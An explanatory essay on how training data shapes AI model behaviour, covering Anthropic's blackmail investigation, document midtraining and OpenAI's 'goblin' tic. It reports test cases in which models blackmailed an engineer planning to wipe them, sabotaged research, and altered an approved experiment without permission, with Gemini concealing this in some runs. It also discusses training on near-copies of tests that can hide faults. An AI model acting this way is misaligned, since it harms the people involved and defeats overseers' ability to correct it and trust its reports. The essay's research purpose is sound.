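Fortier and colleagues conclude that example replies can amplify a model's habits but can't introduce new ones. But in their own results, the model did pick up an odd image for time when the training set included five to seven copies of the same example, still less than 1% of the set. Repeating examples this way would only replace one stock answer with another.

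The researchers also tested pretrained models directly. With a plain prompt, the metaphors varied. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", Llama compared time to a river in 87% of answers, and OLMo 3 compared it to a thief in 85%. The models had therefore already learned these favourites in pretraining, and an assistant-like opening was enough to make them common. Some of the pretraining text may have come from chatbots, so the models could have been imitating earlier assistants.

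The evidence about later stages of training is mixed. Fortier and colleagues found that answers from the open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning and became only slightly more so afterwards. Peeperkorn and colleagues had found that stories lost the most variety during training on preferences. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Peeperkorn's team began each story with a different human opening, which may have kept the stories varied until later in training. Fortier and colleagues also rely here on similarity scores above 0.7, but Schaeffer's team found scores that high even between answers with different ideas. Fortier's counts of rivers and sandwiches don't have this weakness, but they cover only five topics and one fine-tuned model.

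## What developers traced to gaps in their own training data

A company that trains a model can search the training examples, change them and retrain it, which outsiders usually can't do with a commercial assistant. In spring 2026, Anthropic published an investigation of this kind into why its models had blackmailed people in tests, and OpenAI published one into why its models kept mentioning goblins.

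### Safety training without tools

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several developers in fictional situations where the models could use tools such as an email account. In one test, the model reads a company's emails and learns that a man called Kyle is about to have it wiped and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

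*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, considers three possible causes. Training meant to make Claude harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Training in other skills might have encouraged it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that Claude fell back on its pretraining prior in situations where it had no examples.

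When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, almost all its safety data was chat without tools. That had been enough while people mostly chatted with models, but it didn't show Claude how to behave when acting on its own. The team concluded that this gap was largely responsible for Claude's bad behavior in the test. On this account, Claude treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it based on what it learned in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude learned what to expect of an AI mainly from science fiction, where AIs often behave badly.

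To check this, they changed the AI's name in a test about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved often as Claude, but much more often under randomly chosen names. Its safety training seems to have been partly tied to a character called Claude, so it had less influence when the prompt described someone else. The test doesn't show where the bad behaviour came from, because a habit picked up while learning to code could equally have appeared when the model was no longer acting as Claude.

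Anthropic also trained a smaller model with a scaled-down version of its process, focused on safety data. Misbehaviour fell slightly and soon levelled off, as one would expect if the data neither encouraged it nor taught the model to avoid it.

The other evidence is that filling the gap worked and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. This doesn't prove that the gap caused the fault, because better examples could also correct a fault with another cause. The reinforcement learning in that experiment also used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about whether training in other skills had contributed to the fault.

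### Right actions, with and without reasons

To supply the missing examples, the team had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests, each with a goal and an unethical way of reaching it. A judge model then selected about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had behaved well. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these lowered its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

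Next, the team had the model write new replies with extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. The new replies were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, while the old ones had often just ignored the chance to cheat. With the best instructions, the rate fell to about 3%.

In the most efficient examples, which didn't resemble the tests at all, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on what automated defences may shut down without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure, explains why the decision belongs to the people who run the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

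| Examples added | Tokens | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, filtered for right actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice worked as well as a set 28 times as large. It also improved the model's results on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment, outperforming both sizes of the near-copy set. None of the request types in the advice match the situations in the tests, but its replies share a way of weighing right and wrong that can apply to any subject, much as the 80 answers in PALMS shared a set of positions.

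Claude wrote the advice in several steps. In the last, it read each transcript alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's written principles and rewrote the reply to fit them better. The rate was 19% without this step, hardly better than with no extra examples, but 2% without the step that improved the prompts. Improving the replies therefore mattered far more here than improving the prompts. A developer who counted only the kinds of request covered would have rated the good and bad versions equally.

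Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that the reasons in an example matter more than the action. But their comparisons don't isolate the reasons, because rewriting a reply can also change its tone, length and judgement.

A more direct comparison found little benefit from giving reasons for rules. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b three versions of the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one told the model to obey because the document assigned the rules, and one justified the other rules by America's interests. They then rewarded the model for breaking the rule against harm whenever a harmful request looked like a mathematics problem. The model ended up giving harmful answers about equally often with all three versions.

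That experiment is an unusually hard test of giving reasons, and America's interests are an odd reason for avoiding harm. The team also trained each version only once. Khursheed and colleagues cite a contrary result, so it remains unclear when reasons help. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules as an excuse for breaking them.

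Anthropic's most direct test of the gap didn't change the users' messages. Its safety tasks for reinforcement learning were mostly harmful requests in a plain chat. The team gave some of them longer, more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that were no use for the request. Misbehaviour on the tests then fell slightly faster during training, though the design can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the new instructions. The result resembles the letter-replacement experiments, where varying the surrounding text helped a model apply rules it had never seen.

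Models wrote almost all of the prompts and replies in this data, so the results concern missing situations and the content of replies. They don't show whether skilled human writers would have done better or worse.

### Documents in place of example replies

A developer can also describe how the assistant should behave instead of demonstrating it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about this text, some of them critical. They also generated stories about AI systems behaving well. They trained a pretrained model on these documents and stories as if they were more pretraining text, then fine-tuned it on a small set of ordinary conversations.

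Developers tried to change the pretraining prior so that a model without a relevant example would fall back on a better default. Training on a collection of more than 300 million tokens cut the rate of blackmail from over 60% to 25%. With more emphasis on positive stories, the rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many showed an AI calmly handling a difficult conversation.

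The team also turned the same documents into questions and answers. Models trained on these recalled the constitution less well and made up more about it. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that pretraining gets a model used to learning facts from documents, whereas a reply full of unfamiliar facts may teach it that the assistant invents things. Gekhman and colleagues had found a similar danger in example replies that contain new facts. The two formats performed more similarly on open-ended questions about values, so example replies may still be a good way to teach behaviour.

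*Model Spec Midtraining* tests the same approach and reports that training a model on documents before fine-tuning can change what it learns from later examples. Three of the paper's five authors also worked on Anthropic's study, so it is not an independent check.

A separate group, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), tested the method under harder conditions in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They used Gemma and GLM, two families of models that anyone can download, and invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. The clerk could follow a charter of fairness rules or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a GLM model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 example replies in which both approaches led to the same choice.

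In new cases where the two approaches led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The team then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the clerk went against the charter and chose the cheapest crew. This cut the rate to 13%, even though the training data also included a large amount of description of the charter. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter as before.

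Documents did somewhat better at making up for missing examples. In another experiment, the example replies demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. On the other two, the documents raised the GLM model's compliance from 19% to 53% and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two rules without showing anyone applying them. In a second setting, which used an invented version of Python, fine-tuning on examples of some rules made models follow the other rules less.

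Baines and colleagues ran most settings only once and expect that large developers have better methods. They also cite work at OpenAI by Korbak and colleagues (2026), in which the effect of such documents tended to disappear during later training in reasoning. The effect persisted in Anthropic's experiment, but the later training there rewarded the kind of behaviour the documents described.

### What a perfect score covers

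Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the original test. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, this is weak evidence of better behavior, because Anthropic had trained both on near-copies of the test. Such training can hide a fault without removing it. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the near-copies.

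The published scenarios have also become too familiar to be informative. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail test and a corporate espionage test on four models from three companies. It reports that all four now refuse such scenarios and that a real test needs harder, less public ones.

In one scenario from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a model works as a research assistant at an AI company and has objected to an experiment that the team has approved. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, Opus 4.5 in eight and Opus 4.7 in two. The Claude models told the team what they had done. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and concealed it in 11.

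The researchers searched for situations in which models would fail, and refined this one mainly on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figures therefore don't rank the models or show how often they would fail this way in real use. They do show that a model that has stopped blackmailing people can still override its users in a situation the old tests didn't include.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations, that they experimented mostly on small and medium-sized models, and that they don't fully understand why several of the remedies work. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

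### A reward that bred goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a problem of style. In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. Researchers checked its verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The model used the words in metaphors, and the increase caused little concern.

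The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and the first clue was that it was concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. This option, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned them, on average, about 78 times as often as other responses.

The instruction didn't mention goblins, so OpenAI looked at the training. One reward used during reinforcement learning encouraged the Nerdy style. The team compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets the team examined, this reward tended to score the answers with those words higher.

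That explains the Nerdy answers, but the other third of the mentions came from answers without that personality. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy instruction, and found that both rates grew by nearly the same proportion. It infers that the habit had spread from the Nerdy personality to the rest. The parallel growth is consistent with that, but another reward that favoured goblins everywhere could also have caused it, and the report describes no training run without the Nerdy reward.

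The habit also spread through example replies. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and when OpenAI searched the examples for GPT-5.5, it found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were relevant. A model trained on such examples uses these words more often from the start, so there are more uses for a later reward to reinforce, as in Reflection's formula.

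OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training. Although it never had a Nerdy option, it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did outside that personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them in Codex, its programming assistant. This is the best sign that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy personality. But OpenAI doesn't say what share of the examples contained the words, or how a model trained without those examples would have behaved, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the reuse contributed.

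The goblins began with a reward, so they are not evidence against hand-written replies. A model can also pick up a pet phrase from a human writer, but the model's copying doesn't make the writer use it more often. When a developer takes the next set of examples from the model's own answers, the habit can get stronger with each round of training.

### Testing a developer's explanation

Reports like these describe faults that nobody introduced on purpose, in products with millions of users. Researchers designing a laboratory experiment would not have thought to look for goblins. Only the developer has the usage records, the rewards and the earlier versions of the model, and the developer also decides which investigations to publish and how to measure success. Outsiders can't repeat the work without the data, but they can test whether the proposed mechanism operates in other models.

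In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on replies that always included the word "goblin", each time under one fixed instruction, and then counted how often the word appeared under other instructions. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", the word spread widely to replies under other instructions. Training under a playful persona mostly confined it to that persona, where it appeared about 62 percentage points more often than under other instructions.

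Across four habits and 15 instructions, habits generally spread more widely when the instruction left the model's internal activity close to its default state. The farther the activity was from that state, the more the habit tended to stay confined, with a correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. A habit can therefore spread beyond a personality, as OpenAI believes, but it doesn't always do so.

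These models are far smaller than OpenAI's and learned from example replies, whereas ChatGPT's Nerdy habit came from reinforcement learning. Still, the result makes the reuse of answers more important to the explanation. If a playful persona tends to keep a habit confined to that persona, mentions of goblins would spread more easily once they appeared in general-purpose examples.

When the training data are public, researchers can test whether the data caused a fault. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, whose developers published all its data. The researchers used a language model to label features of every prompt and reply. For a given faulty answer, their program finds the most similar training replies and counts the features that the prompts for those replies share.

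Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with code nobody had asked for. Its developer, Ai2, traced this to training prompts written in elaborate language. The word "elucidate", for instance, appeared about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses came from a single set of programming examples. Just 220 prompts about Tülu 3's identity, out of 940,000, were enough to make it sometimes answer that Ai2 had also made other companies' models.

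Such matches are only correlations, so for one fault the team changed the data and retrained the model. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 wrongly replied that he hadn't. About 250 of its training examples correct a false premise in a question of this form, such as that James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model had learned to reject all such questions, even those with true premises.

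Murray and colleagues trained some versions of the model with fewer of these corrections, and others with added examples that answered questions about real inventions. Both changes made the model reject fewer true claims, and every version still rejected more than 90% of the false ones.
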